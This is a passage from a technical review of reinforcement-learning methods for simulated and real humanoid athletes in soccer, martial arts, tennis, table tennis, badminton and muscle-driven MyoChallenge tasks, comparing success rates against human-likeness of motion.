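| SOCCERBOT without TSI | 95.80% | 87.76% | 98.12% | 100% | 0.252 | 0.587 |

AMP's movements were closest to the human training clips, but it trapped fewer than a quarter of the passes. PPO's movements were furthest from the clips, yet it trapped more passes than SOCCERBOT. SOCCERBOT had the best results in kicking and dribbling, and its movements were closer to the clips than those of LATENT, the only other complete method that learned all four skills reliably.

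AMP's results depend partly on the weight of its style reward, which Shao and colleagues do not report. A lower weight might have improved trapping but increased the distance from the clips. The table therefore shows one point on AMP's trade-off between success and style.

PPO kicks much better in Shao and colleagues' work than in SMPLOlympics, where it never succeeded at the penalty kick. The reward formulas may explain the difference. Before contact, Shao and colleagues reward the robot for getting behind the ball and bringing a foot near it, with at most 4 points a step from the kicking terms. After contact, the robot can earn up to 22 points a step from further terms, including 10 for standing still. Even a light tap therefore increases the reward, and training can improve the kick from there.

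Dribbling, by contrast, gives little reward for partial success. The main term is worth up to 8 points a step, but it falls steeply when the ball's velocity differs from the command. A ball rolling in the right direction at half the commanded speed earns about 0.5 points, and a ball at rest earns practically nothing. A robot that stands 40 centimetres behind a motionless ball can earn 2 points a step for its position, and it loses 200 points if the episode ends in failure. Standing there may have been a stable solution for PPO. PPO's average error in ball speed was 99.8 per cent, which suggests that the ball hardly moved, although Shao and colleagues do not describe what the robot did.

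SOCCERBOT's weakness is trapping. It tends to block fast passes with an extended leg, and the ball then rebounds too far to count as stopped. The two reduced versions, one without the prior and one without TSI, trapped better. They also had higher average success rates across the four skills, at 94.5 and 95.4 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for the full system.

The evidence for TSI comes from difficult starting positions. In a separate test with a motionless ball at medium distance, the full system kicked successfully in 87.0 per cent of trials, compared with 34.3 per cent without TSI. The evidence for the prior, which concerns likeness to human motion, is weak. Removing the prior raised the distance from the training clips by only 0.008, while removing TSI, which contains no human motion, raised it by 0.026. Shao and colleagues give no error bars for these distances, so the smaller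 difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers calculated the distances in simulation only. On a real G1, they measured accuracy over 20 trials of each skill. The average error in kicking speed rose from 8 to 47 per cent, and a trapped ball travelled 1.07 metres after contact instead of 0.31. They suggest that the rigid simulated ball is partly responsible, because a real ball deforms when the foot hits it.

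### Posture terms in the PPO baseline

PPO in this comparison used no human recordings, but for all four skills, the task reward was combined with the same terms that shape movement directly. The robot earns up to 0.5 points per step for keeping its torso upright. It loses points for changing its joint targets abruptly, landing hard, approaching its joint limits and moving its upper body away from a default pose.

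These terms rule out some of the cruder solutions that PPO found in SMPLOlympics. A golfer that had to keep its torso upright would lose reward for lowering its pelvis to the ball. A policy trained with only the task reward may therefore stray further from the training clips than PPO's distance of 0.328. But the terms do not always favour human movement. The penalty on the upper body, for example, discourages the arm swing that people use when they run. Shao and colleagues did not train PPO without the shared terms, so the effect of those terms on its score is unknown.

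In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained the Robotis OP3, a real humanoid robot 51 centimetres tall, to play one against one without using human motion capture. When they rewarded the agent only for goals scored and conceded, it learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When they added a penalty for being on the ground and small rewards for walking forwards and towards the ball, it got up and stood still.

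Haarnoja and colleagues trained two skills separately before the full game. One policy learned to score while staying upright, in episodes that ended if the robot fell. The other learned to get up, with a reward based on how closely the robot's joints and torso matched a target pose. They took three key poses from the robot's existing scripted routine for getting up from its front or back, and the targets could lie anywhere between them. The match policy first learned to imitate both skills and then improved on them in games against earlier copies of itself.

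Two more reward terms protected the hardware. Energetic kicks and strides broke the gears in the knees, so a penalty discouraged high knee torques. The robot also tended to lean forwards, which made it faster in simulation but often made the real robot fall. It therefore earned a small reward for keeping its torso within 11.5 degrees of upright. With these terms, the policies rarely broke knee gears and still scored goals.

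The finished robot walked at 0.57 metres a second, nearly three times as fast as the scripted controller, and got up in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52. Its walking, kicking and blocking were recognisable, but it turned by spinning on a corner of one foot, which suits its flat, rigid feet and would look odd in a person. The penalties had removed movements that damaged the robot or made it fall, but this turn remained because it did neither.

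### Human movement in an inhuman order

SOCCERBOT's advantage over PPO nearly disappears on human clips that no method had used in training. Its MMD² is 0.102 (31 per cent) lower than PPO's on the training clips, but only 0.021 (less than 4 per cent) lower on the unseen clips. LATENT and both reduced versions of SOCCERBOT are slightly further from the unseen clips than PPO is, even though all three act through human-derived codes. Most of the apparent gain in human-likeness is therefore closeness to the training clips in particular.

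AMP's distance from the human clips is 48 per cent lower than PPO's on the training set and 46 per cent lower on the unseen set. The unseen clips could show movements unlike those the robots perform, which would increase the distance for every method, but the measure can still register an improvement on them. Part of AMP's result may come from its failures, because a robot that stops chasing the ball and walks normally can look more human than one that lunges after a pass. Shao and colleagues do not separate successful episodes from failed ones in the comparison.

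They also give no distance between the two sets of human clips. AMP's 0.308 would be excellent if different groups of human players were themselves 0.3 apart on this measure, but if they were 0.02 apart, even the best method would still be far from matching human motion.

Earlier work suggests that a latent space learned from human motion does not guarantee human technique. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), Liu, Lever and colleagues trained teams of two simulated humanoids, each with 56 controllable joint axes. They used about 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion capture from scripted football scenes, which recorded the players but not the ball. They cut the recordings into snippets of four to eight seconds, trained a separate policy to imitate each one, and distilled these policies into a single motor module. The module turns a code of 60 numbers into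 joint targets, much like the decoder in PULSE.

The players then practised four drills through this module: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. Liu and colleagues distilled the best policy for each drill into a "drill prior", which favours the drill's typical movements without needing information about the target. During matches, training penalised a player for departing from a mixture of the four priors. A player whose movements were close to any one prior received only a small penalty, so it could switch between running, dribbling and shooting as the game required. After six weeks of training, the players could recover from falls, dribble around opponents and pass.

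Liu and colleagues repeated the training without the drill priors but kept the motor module and the rewards for approaching the ball and moving it towards the goal. In two of three runs, the players rolled across the pitch instead of running. In the third, they ran but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands, which the simulated game had no rule against.

The module was trained only on recordings of footballers, but the simulated players found sequences of codes that no footballer would use. Each code controls a short stretch of movement, and the module does not force these stretches into a human order. Peng and colleagues had described this weakness in latent spaces generally. The drill priors corrected it without new recordings, because they came from policies trained by reward on smaller tasks. Recognisable football here depended on the choice of drills as well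 as on human data.

SOCCERBOT is less prone to such failures. Its prior supplies a likely next movement at every step, the penalty on large corrections keeps the policy close to that movement, and the shared reward for an upright torso discourages rolling.

### Martial artists judge the technique

A statistical distance can rank methods without showing what an expert would find wrong with a movement. In *Learning Martial Arts Motion Skills for Animating Opponents in VR Sparring Games*, Wen, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners to rate simulated fighters that used Tang Soo Do, a Korean martial art. The researchers recorded five black belts, kept about seven minutes of their movement and doubled it by mirroring every clip. They then pretrained a humanoid with ASE and trained it further to strike a cube at thigh, trunk or head height, or to evade a sphere that represented an incoming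 strike.

A strike counted only if a designated body part, such as a hand or foot, hit the cube hard enough and knocked it far enough from upright. The task reward had a weight of 0.9 and the style reward 0.1. Success reached about 97, 95 and 98 per cent at the three heights and about 97 per cent for evasion. ASE's failure to kick or dribble in the soccer comparison therefore does not reflect a general inability to support contact with a target.

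Eight people with at least five years of martial arts experience watched 27 clips and rated statements about them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They judged whether each movement looked physically plausible, was smooth and showed proper form. The average rating was 5.58 for whether the fighter convincingly struck the target and 5.62 for whether it convincingly evaded the threat, both between "slightly agree" and "agree".

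Wen and colleagues contrast these moderate ratings with the success rates above 95 per cent. The two scales cannot be compared directly, but the participants' comments show what the automatic test missed. A blow could count even if it landed with the wrong surface of the hand or foot, or with poor alignment and timing. One participant criticised a punch for its weak hip rotation and for failing to pull back the opposite hand properly. Others found that weight shifts were too slight, techniques lacked a sharp finish, or the parts of a combination did not connect with the right rhythm.

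These are faults within a recognisable technique, unlike a golf shot made with the pelvis. The study does not show that ASE caused that difference, because the participants rated no fighter trained without human motion. They saw some of the original recordings as examples beforehand but did not rate them, so it is unclear whether a real black belt would have received 5.6 or 6.9. They also knew about the project when they rated the fighters, which may have made them more generous or more critical.

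MMD² has the opposite strengths. Shao and colleagues could apply it to every method, including PPO, but they could not learn from a single number that a kicking leg swung too late or that the hips failed to turn. If their features describe individual moments, a kick that lasts a fraction of a second would also affect the score much less than the running around it. Neither study used both measures on the same movements, so there is no direct evidence that a lower MMD² corresponds to what an experienced player or fighter would consider better technique.

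## Table tennis and tennis

Racket sports show whether an odd stroke makes it harder for an agent to play the next one. A penalty taker can fall over after the kick without affecting the shot, but in a rally another ball arrives within a second or two, and a player who is off balance or out of position will probably miss it. Racket sports also require finer control than kicking, because a small error in the angle of the racket sends the ball well away from its target.

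### A paddle in place of a hand

In *SMPLOlympics*, the table-tennis paddle replaces the player's right hand and is a disc with a radius of 8 centimetres. The tennis racket is a disc with a radius of 15 centimetres. The simulator launches balls from the other side at varying speeds, and the player must return each one to a random target. The episode ends when the player misses a ball or hits one out.

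The reward depends on whether the racket has touched the ball. Let $d$ be the distance between racket and ball, and $\ell$ the distance between the ball's predicted landing point and the target, both in metres. In tennis, the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \exp(-d^2) & \text{before contact} \\ 1 + \exp(-\ell^2) & \text{after contact} \end{cases}$$

In table tennis, the second line becomes $1 + \exp(-\ell^2) + N$, where $N$ is the number of successful hits in the episode. Each returned ball therefore adds 1 to the reward at every later step that follows a contact.

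Neither formula has a term for the stroke, the stance or the recovery. A player can swing in any way that brings the racket to the ball, and it benefits from returning to a ready position only if that helps it reach the next ball.

| Method | Tennis, hits per episode | Tennis, error | Table tennis, hits per episode | Table tennis, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.76 | 1.92 m | 1.01 | 0.06 m |
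| AMP | 3.95 | 5.30 m | 1.10 | 0.13 m |
| PULSE | 2.48 | 3.50 m | 0.74 | 0.19 m |
| PULSE+AMP | 2.62 | 3.64 m | 1.83 | 0.23 m |

In both sports, PPO hit more balls than PULSE and placed them more accurately, but with a swing that *HumanoidOlympics* calls inhuman. PULSE's motion prior made it move like a person but did not improve its performance.

PPO averaged 2.76 hits in tennis and PULSE 2.48, which is a small difference. If every ball were equally hard and a player returned each with probability $p$, the player would average $p/(1-p)$ hits before the first miss. Under that assumption, PPO returned about 73 per cent of balls and PULSE about 71 per cent. With one result per method, another training run could reverse that order.

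Table tennis fits this simple model less well, because PPO often failed on the second shot. Its accurate first stroke may have left it badly placed for the next ball, although Luo and colleagues do not analyse its posture after contact. Human-like movement alone did not solve the problem either, as PULSE averaged 0.74 hits and so must have failed to return any ball in at least 26 per cent of episodes.

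### Which players aim

The tennis errors are easier to interpret when compared with those of two simple strategies. If the targets were spread evenly over the opponent's half of the court, which is 11.9 metres long and 8.2 metres wide, a player that sent every ball to the centre of that half would miss by 3.9 metres on average. A player whose shots landed at random points in that half would miss by an average of 5.3 metres.

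AMP's error is 5.30 metres, so its shots show no sign of aiming. PULSE and PULSE+AMP do only slightly better than a player that always hits to the centre. Of the four methods, only PPO clearly steers the ball towards the target.

The reward formula provides little guidance for aiming on a court of this size. Its landing term gives 0.37 points a step when the ball lands a metre from the target, 0.02 at two metres and 0.0001 at three. A player whose shots land four metres away therefore gains almost nothing by bringing them a metre closer.

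The same formula works much better on a table, where the opponent's half measures only 1.37 by 1.53 metres. Hitting every ball to its centre would give an average error of about 55 centimetres, and all four methods did far better. But the landing term gives good players nearly the same reward. An error of 6 centimetres scores 0.996 points and an error of 23 centimetres scores 0.95, while another hit adds a full point per step. PULSE+AMP therefore loses very little reward by being less accurate than PPO and gains far more by returning the second ball.

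PPO's advantage in accuracy may come from its direct control of the wrist. If the ball bounced off the racket like light off a mirror, turning the racket by 1 degree would turn the shot by 2 degrees. Over 20 metres on a tennis court, that would move the landing point by about 70 centimetres. PULSE can set the wrist angle only through a code that also sets the rest of the body's pose.

### AMP before, during and after contact

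AMP hit the most balls in tennis. It moved like a tennis player between shots but switched to inhuman movements at the moment of contact. *HumanoidOlympics* describes the same pattern in table tennis.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the task reward and the style reward. The formulas suggest that the two rewards take turns in controlling the body:

- While the ball is far away, the task reward hardly depends on what the player does. At a distance of three metres, the term for bringing the racket to the ball is almost zero. The player can increase its reward only by moving like the people in the clips.
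- When the ball comes within about a metre, the position of the racket starts to matter, and a miss would end the episode.
- After contact, the ball's path determines the task reward for the rest of its flight, whatever the player does. Style again becomes the only thing that the player can improve.

Under these conditions, a player loses little reward by using an inhuman stroke. With both rewards weighted at one half, it loses at most 2.5 points of style reward for five steps (a sixth of a second) of completely unnatural movement. Returning the ball earns at least half a point per step after weighting, or at least 15 points during a one-second flight. It also keeps the episode going, which gives the player more time to collect style reward.

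This also explains why AMP could play tennis well by one measure and badly by another. In the hurdles, standing still was the safest way to keep earning style reward. In tennis, the episode ends as soon as the ball passes the player, so the player has to hit it. Where the ball lands matters much less, as long as it stays in court. Luo and colleagues also think that the AMP player ignored the target because longer rallies earned more style reward.

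A human stroke that returned the ball equally well would earn both rewards, so the conflict arises only if the policy cannot find such a stroke or the discriminator does not classify it as human. The account does not establish which. The clips came from video, and video-based pose estimates are often poor at the wrist, so the discriminator's examples may have been worst at contact, when precision mattered most. Luo and colleagues did not retrain AMP with other reward weights or better recordings of contact, either of which would help to separate these explanations.

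### Video before and after correction

The style reward was most useful in table tennis when Luo and colleagues combined it with PULSE. PULSE alone averaged 0.74 hits and AMP alone 1.10, while the two together averaged 1.83. In the penalty kick, the same combination performed much worse than PULSE alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that in table tennis PULSE supplied the motor skills for quick reactions, and that the video clips guided the policy towards proper strokes.

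The quality of those clips made a large difference. When Luo and colleagues trained PULSE+AMP on video estimates they had not corrected in the simulator, it averaged only 0.91 hits, little more than PULSE without video.

Raw estimates contain jitter and sudden jumps in speed. A simulated body cannot reproduce this jitter, and the AMP discriminator receives the speed of every joint, so it can probably distinguish the clips from the policy's movement by the jitter alone. A good forehand would then earn hardly any more style reward than a bad one. After correction, the policy can match the movements in the clips.

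Accuracy did not improve along with the number of hits. The average error was 18 centimetres with raw clips and 23 centimetres with corrected ones. The reward formula gives much more for an extra hit than for 5 centimetres of accuracy, so this trade-off increases the policy's reward. However, the experiment compares single training runs and does not show whether the extra hits came from better strokes or from quicker recovery between them.

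Using a simulator to correct motion taken from video was already an established method. In 2023, Zhang, Makoviychuk and colleagues trained simulated tennis players on a large collection of match recordings (*Learning Physically Simulated Tennis Skills from Broadcast Videos*). One policy learned to imitate the corrected motion. Another chose movements from a compact space learned from the videos, and could override parts of a movement that the videos had captured badly. The resulting players hit serves, forehands and backhands with different spins, and kept up long rallies against each other.

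Later papers call this system Vid2Player3D. It avoided some of the difficulty of real movement because its simulated joints could exert unlimited torque and an external force could help the body keep its balance. Researchers who wanted to use the approach on a robot had to work without either.

### Tennis from five hours of fragments

In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 robot to return tennis balls using LATENT, the system that also appeared in the soccer comparison. They recorded five amateur players for five hours in total, in an area of only 3 by 5 metres. The recordings contain separate forehands, backhands, side shuffles and crossover steps, but no matches and no information about how to combine these movements to reach a ball.

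LATENT builds its space of codes from these recordings in the same way as PULSE, but Zhang and colleagues made two main changes.

Motion capture records the wrist poorly during a fast swing, and fitting the motion to a robot adds further errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore left the right wrist out of the code space and randomly disturbed its movement during training, so that the rest of the body learned to stay balanced whatever the wrist did. The tennis policy controls the wrist directly.

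The second change is the latent action barrier, which limits how far the policy may depart from likely human movement. PULSE lets the policy add a correction of any size to the prior's average code. In LATENT, the code is

$$z_t = \mu^p_t + \lambda\,\sigma^p_t \tanh(u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the policy's output, and $\mu^p_t$ and $\sigma^p_t$ are the average and the spread of likely codes in the current state. The tanh function squeezes each number in $u_t$ into the range from −1 to 1, so no number in the code can move more than $\lambda$ spreads from its average. With $\lambda = 2$, for example, a number with a spread of 0.1 could change by at most 0.2, while one with a spread of 1 could change by up to 2. The policy has more freedom where people's movements vary and less where they do not.

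Without such a limit, a policy can combine human movements in an unnatural way, as the players that rolled across the football pitch did. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that keeps switching between kinds of step while it runs to the ball. Its movement is jerky, but it may still reach the ball in time.

The robot was tested in simulation over 10,000 trials. A return counted as successful if it landed within 2.5 metres of the target. The table gives the results for forehands and backhands. Lower acceleration means smoother movement, and lower torque means the motors work less hard.

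| Method | Forehand success | Forehand error | Backhand success | Joint acceleration, forehand | Joint torque, forehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 41.32% | 4.71 m | 36.81% | 46.52 | 13.79 |
| ASE | 63.47% | 3.62 m | 55.22% | 38.91 | 11.84 |
| PULSE | 71.85% | 3.01 m | 63.38% | 32.44 | 9.76 |
| LATENT without wrist control | 82.36% | 3.41 m | 68.94% | 26.72 | 8.85 |
| LATENT without barrier | 93.12% | 2.17 m | 76.96% | 37.64 | 12.53 |
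| LATENT | 96.52% | 1.32 m | 82.10% | 25.61 | 7.40 |

Removing direct wrist control lowers forehand success by 14 percentage points and more than doubles the error, but the movement stays almost as smooth. This supports the idea that PULSE's weak aim in SMPLOlympics came from poor control of the racket. Removing the barrier lowers forehand success by only 3 points, but raises joint acceleration by 47 per cent and torque by 69 per cent. A policy can therefore play nearly as well with much rougher movement, even when it draws on human skills.

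Joint acceleration and torque are indirect measures of naturalness, because a robot that stood still would score perfectly on both and a real tennis stroke needs fast acceleration. Zhang and colleagues do not measure how closely LATENT's motion matches the recordings. In the soccer comparison, which measured this with MMD², LATENT's motion was no closer than PPO's to human clips that LATENT had not been trained on.

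LATENT's reward also shapes the movement more than the one in SMPLOlympics does. It penalises high torque, sudden changes in action and violations of stroke style, and adds a small bonus for keeping the pelvis facing forwards. LATENT's smoother play therefore comes partly from the reward, as well as from the human data and the barrier.

PPO without human data failed to learn the task at all, and so did Vid2Player3D's approach without an external force to steady the robot. Zhang and colleagues did not test LATENT with fewer or different recordings, so PPO's failure is their only evidence for what human data adds to the score. That failure is hard to reconcile with SMPLOlympics, where PPO returned tennis balls without recordings. The SMPLOlympics player had stronger joints and started at the centre of the baseline, while the G1 started at random places on the court and had to return eight balls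 in a row, launched two seconds apart.

The robot also played against people. Over 20 rallies, it succeeded on 90.90 per cent of forehands and 77.78 per cent of backhands, but in this test any ball that landed in court counted as a success. These percentages match 10 of 11 forehands and 7 of 9 backhands, so they probably describe only 20 shots. The results show that the technique works on a real robot, but there are too few shots to compare the two strokes reliably.

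### PPO can hit almost every ball

*Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots with Adaptive Motion Planning* (2026) reports a very different result for training without human data. Its system, AdaPT, teaches the G1 to play in the style of Rafael Nadal, Roger Federer or Novak Djokovic. The recordings, three to four and a half hours for each player, come from broadcast video, and a physics-based tracker corrects them as in SMPLOlympics. All methods in the rally comparison use the same observations and rewards.

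The paper measures style with a Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of joint movements. For a single feature with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, it is

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

The full version also accounts for how the features vary together. The result depends on the choice of features and their units. If a robot bends its knee 20 degrees more than a person on average, with the same spread, the distance is 400 in degrees but 0.12 in radians. The distances are therefore comparable only within one study.

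| Method | Hits, Nadal | Hits, Federer | Hits, Djokovic | Distance, Nadal | Distance, Federer | Distance, Djokovic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 97.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 297.3 | 299.0 | 307.7 |
| AMP | 98.1% | 65.1% | 21.6% | 172.1 | 116.0 | 66.9 |
| PULSE | 86.2% | 92.2% | 86.1% | 29.7 | 17.9 | 32.9 |
| Vid2Player3D | 82.6% | 81.5% | 83.2% | 5.1 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| AdaPT | 91.5% | 96.3% | 92.3% | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

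PPO hit more balls than AdaPT, which was trained with human recordings, and PPO's shots landed about as close to the target. In a rally, the recordings did not make the robot more successful, but they made it move more like the players, reducing its distance from their movement from about 300 to about 6. They also made its play much calmer. The paper's measure of motion intensity was more than five times as high for PPO as for AdaPT.

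PPO's success here shows that neither the robot nor the sport caused its failure in the LATENT experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that the robot has less ground to cover in AdaPT's rally training, where balls land no more than 1.5 metres to either side of it. The policy also receives a prediction of the ball's future path. Neither study varies these conditions to find out when PPO stops learning.

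Across the three players, the closer AMP came to a player's recorded movement, the more balls it missed. This trade-off appeared in a different part of the game than in SMPLOlympics. AMP's strokes looked fairly human, but its footwork became distorted when it had to reach the ball. Unnatural movement under AMP may therefore appear wherever the task is hardest, which can be at contact for one player and on the way to the ball for another.

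AdaPT keeps style and physics further apart than PULSE or LATENT. A planner uses a model of the professional's play to generate a movement as a series of poses, without forces. A tracker then drives the robot to follow the poses. The planner can also speed up or slow down the movement to suit the ball. This separation protects the style, but the robot reacts more slowly and depends on a good prediction of the ball's path.

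Those weaknesses show on the real robot. In Federer's style, AdaPT hit 96.3 per cent of balls in simulation, but in the laboratory it hit 64 per cent on the forehand and 48 per cent on the backhand. The developers could not compare AdaPT directly with LATENT because they did not have LATENT's full implementation. They used PULSE as a stand-in, but it lacks both the barrier and the separate wrist control.

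HITTER (2025) controls a humanoid table-tennis robot with a high-level planner and a low-level controller, and SMASH (2026) uses cameras mounted on its robot. The AdaPT paper groups both with earlier systems that focused more on hitting and returning the ball than on professional style. Its comparison includes neither system, so it doesn't show what human data adds to table tennis on a real robot.

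### A serve that keeps the ball on the racket

Human data matters more for serving. The robot has to toss the ball, keep its balance and strike within a short time, and random movement rarely achieves all three. PPO's success rate was 1.1 per cent in the Federer set-up and zero in the Djokovic set-up.

For Nadal's serve, PPO apparently succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, but the paper gives no landing error for it. The policy kept the racket attached to the ball. A hit counted if the ball had risen above 1.8 metres and was then within 15 centimetres of the racket's centre near the expected time of impact. Once triggered, the reward for the hit continued until the end of the episode. None of these conditions required the ball to leave the racket, and Nadal's stable starting posture let the robot keep its balance while exploiting them.

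This is specification gaming, because the robot did not serve. Human data improved both the technique and the success rate here. A method that tracked a recorded serve while also earning the task reward hit the ball in at least 99.7 per cent of trials for all three players, and its serves landed about 2 metres from the target.

The task reward can lead a policy to drop parts of the technique even when it has a professional's serve to imitate. Policies tended to neglect the backswing because they could earn the reward for striking the ball without it. AdaPT added a reward around the deepest point of the backswing, with 50 times the weight of the ordinary tracking reward. Without a reward for the toss, the robot also threw the ball too low, which made it easier to hit but left less time for the swing and gave the robot less control over where the serve landed.

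### Badminton with one stroke missing

In *Humanoid Badminton*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) had only about 30 minutes of human video to train their G1 robot. A few recorded strokes cannot cover every height and speed at which a shuttlecock may arrive, so they varied each stroke's point of contact by up to 10 centimetres in each horizontal direction and 5 vertically, along with the racket's speed and angle. The robot learned to adapt the recorded movement to each variation.

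As in LATENT, a planner then learned to return shuttlecocks by choosing codes for these skills. In a final stage, Cui and colleagues added a style reward from a discriminator. The discriminator scores whether the planner uses each code in situations like those where it occurred in the earlier training, rather than scoring the poses directly. The success rates below come from about 1,000 serves per method. In a jump return, both feet are off the ground at contact.

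| Method | Successful returns | Forehand | Backhand | Jump | Distance from reference motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79.0% | 0% | 25.1% | 53.9% | 1,226.88 |
| AMP | 84.6% | 38.4% | 0% | 46.2% | 295.96 |
| Full system without style reward | 89.2% | 24.5% | 25.6% | 39.1% | 205.65 |
| Full system | 88.3% | 34.6% | 32.9% | 20.8% | 42.61 |

An agent's technique can be unnatural because it chooses strokes poorly, as well as because it moves oddly during a stroke. PPO never made a successful forehand return with a foot on the ground, and it jumped for more than two-thirds of the shuttlecocks it returned. A person could play each of these shots but would not choose between them this way. AMP, which had the same human recordings as the full system, never made a successful standing backhand.

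The final style reward brought the robot's movement much closer to the reference motion and almost halved the share of jump returns. Success fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 serves. However, the distance measure favours this system because the reference motion is the robot's own movement from the first stage of training, which the discriminator also learned from. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not neutral between methods.

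When Cui and colleagues trained the robot on recorded human strokes without varying them, it returned only 57.0 per cent of shuttlecocks and never returned one with a standing backhand. A policy trained with PPO and no human data returned 79.0 per cent. A small set of recordings can evidently restrict a policy to movements that do not suit the task.

The timing of the style reward mattered just as much. When the style reward applied from the start of the planner's training, the success rate was only 55.9 per cent, and nearly every return was a forehand. Cui and colleagues suggest that the reward limited exploration before the robot knew how to return a shuttlecock. Their full system first learned to play and then adjusted its style, whereas AMP in SMPLOlympics had to learn both at once.

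## Muscle-driven athletes in MyoChallenge 2025

The athletes in the previous sections have motors at their joints. In simulation, such a motor can usually turn a joint equally hard in both directions, reach full torque instantly and maintain it however fast the joint moves. Human muscles can do none of this. If odd techniques come from bodies that are too capable, giving simulated athletes muscles might remove some of those techniques without the need for recordings of human movement.

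MyoChallenge 2025, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, set two tasks for muscle-driven bodies: returning a table-tennis ball and scoring a penalty past a moving goalkeeper. It attracted 69 teams from more than ten countries. *MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), co-written by members of the winning teams, describes the tasks, the results and the winning methods.

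### How a muscle turns a joint

Both tasks use a Hill-type muscle model, which goes back to A.V. Hill, the physiologist who also wrote about the high jump. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Muscle*, whose method won the table-tennis track, write the force of a muscle as

$$F = a\,F_{\max}\,f_L(l)\,f_V(\dot l) + f_P(l)$$

Here $a$ is the muscle's activation, from 0 to 1, and $F_{\max}$ is the largest active force the muscle can produce at constant length. The factors $f_L$ and $f_V$ adjust that force for the muscle's length $l$ and the speed $\dot l$ at which it changes. The last term is the passive pull of a stretched muscle.

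A muscle can only pull, so a joint needs at least two, one for each direction. *Learning with Muscles* (Wochner, Schumacher and colleagues, 2022) explains how a muscle's length and speed affect its force. Within its normal range, a muscle pulls harder when it is longer, which gives a muscle-driven player an extra reason to take a backswing. It also pulls harder when an outside force stretches it, and more weakly the faster it shortens, an effect that fixed torque limits leave out.

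Muscles also take time to respond. In the model that Zhao and colleagues use, activation rises with a time constant of about 10 milliseconds and falls with one of about 40, and both constants vary with the current activation. From these figures, a resting muscle under full command takes about 33 milliseconds to reach 90 per cent activation, and a fully active muscle takes about 94 milliseconds to fall to 10 per cent when commanded to relax. A player therefore has to start relaxing the driving muscles about a tenth of a second before reversing a swing.

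Finally, many muscles cross each joint, and some cross several joints. The trunk in MyoChallenge has 210 muscles, but its vertebrae move together, so according to Zhao and colleagues it can move in only three independent ways. Very different muscle forces can therefore produce the same movement. Suppose two opposing muscles each pull on a joint with a lever arm of 4 centimetres. Forces of 300 and 100 newtons produce a net torque of 8 newton-metres, and so do forces of 700 and 500. The joint moves identically in both cases, but in the second the muscles mostly work against each other.

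The competition's measure of effort can detect this waste. It is the average of the squared activations over all $n$ actuators:

$$\text{Effort} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2$$

If each muscle in the example can pull with at most 1,000 newtons, regardless of its length and speed, the effort is 0.05 in the first case and 0.37 in the second, but the joint looks the same in both. A muscle-driven athlete can therefore use an unnatural technique in a movement that looks natural, which is impossible for a body with one motor per joint axis.

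### A player without legs and a kicker without arms

The table-tennis player has a trunk and a right arm with a working hand. Of its 275 actuators, 273 are muscles. The other two replace the legs by moving the pelvis directly, forwards and backwards or from side to side. The left arm has no muscles and stays fixed.

This simplification removes footwork from the game. The player cannot stumble, lean too far or arrive on the wrong foot, and it can change direction without pushing against the floor. The pelvis can slide but not turn, so the player lacks the hip rotation that people use in a forehand, and any rotation has to come from the trunk and arm. The two pelvis actuators have none of the limits of muscle. A policy could in principle slide the whole body into the ball to give the paddle speed, although neither paper reports this.

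The hand, by contrast, is more realistic than in SMPLOlympics, where a paddle replaces it. In MyoChallenge, the paddle starts in the grasping position but isn't attached to the hand, so the fingers have to hold it during the stroke.

MyoChallenge (2025) announced the table tennis track as a high-speed rally against an AI opponent, but the scored task was a single return, with a three-second limit according to MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge-2025 Documentations*. The player has to hit the ball exactly once and send it to the other side of the table. Since no second ball follows, the player has no reason to recover its position after the stroke. Wang and colleagues list double hits and double bounces among the conditions that end a trial, but not hitting the ball before it bounces, which loses the point in real table tennis.

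The footballer has legs and the same trunk, with 290 muscles in total, but no arms. People use their arms to balance on the standing leg and to counter the rotation of the kicking leg. The footballer has to do both with its trunk and standing leg, so even a perfect policy might not kick like a person. The ball has a realistic size and weight, and the goal is 7.32 metres wide. An attempt succeeds if the ball is fully inside the net within the time limit. The rules don't cover the run-up, the part of the foot that strikes the ball or whether the player stays on its feet.

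Both bodies also have tendons that cannot stretch, which makes their simulated muscles less capable than real ones in one respect. Human tendons store energy when stretched and return it a moment later, which helps in fast kicks and jumps.

### Three per cent to 64 per cent in table tennis

The competition had two phases. In the first, the ball arrived in nearly the same way every time, and the goalkeeper stood still. In the second, the ball came from a wide range of positions at various speeds, the paddle's weight varied, and the goalkeeper usually moved. The organisers tested each policy on 100 new trials. They ranked teams by success rate, then used effort to rank teams whose success rates were within 10 per cent of each other.

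| Team | Track | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success | Phase 2 effort | Human motion data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActingAI | Table tennis | 100% | 64% | 0.1306 | None reported |
| BioSyn | Table tennis | Outside top three | 60% | 0.1297 | None reported |
| LNSGroup | Table tennis | Outside top three | 61% | 0.8473 | None reported |
| Servette MyoClub | Soccer | 100% | 32% | 1.3174 | 1.8 hours of locomotion |

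The organisers' table-tennis baseline, a PPO policy that controlled muscles in groups, succeeded in about 3 per cent of trials in the first phase. Eleven teams did better, with a median score of 90 per cent, but many of their policies had learned little more than one particular return. CIAO Group's score fell from 96 per cent to 1 per cent when the balls began to vary.

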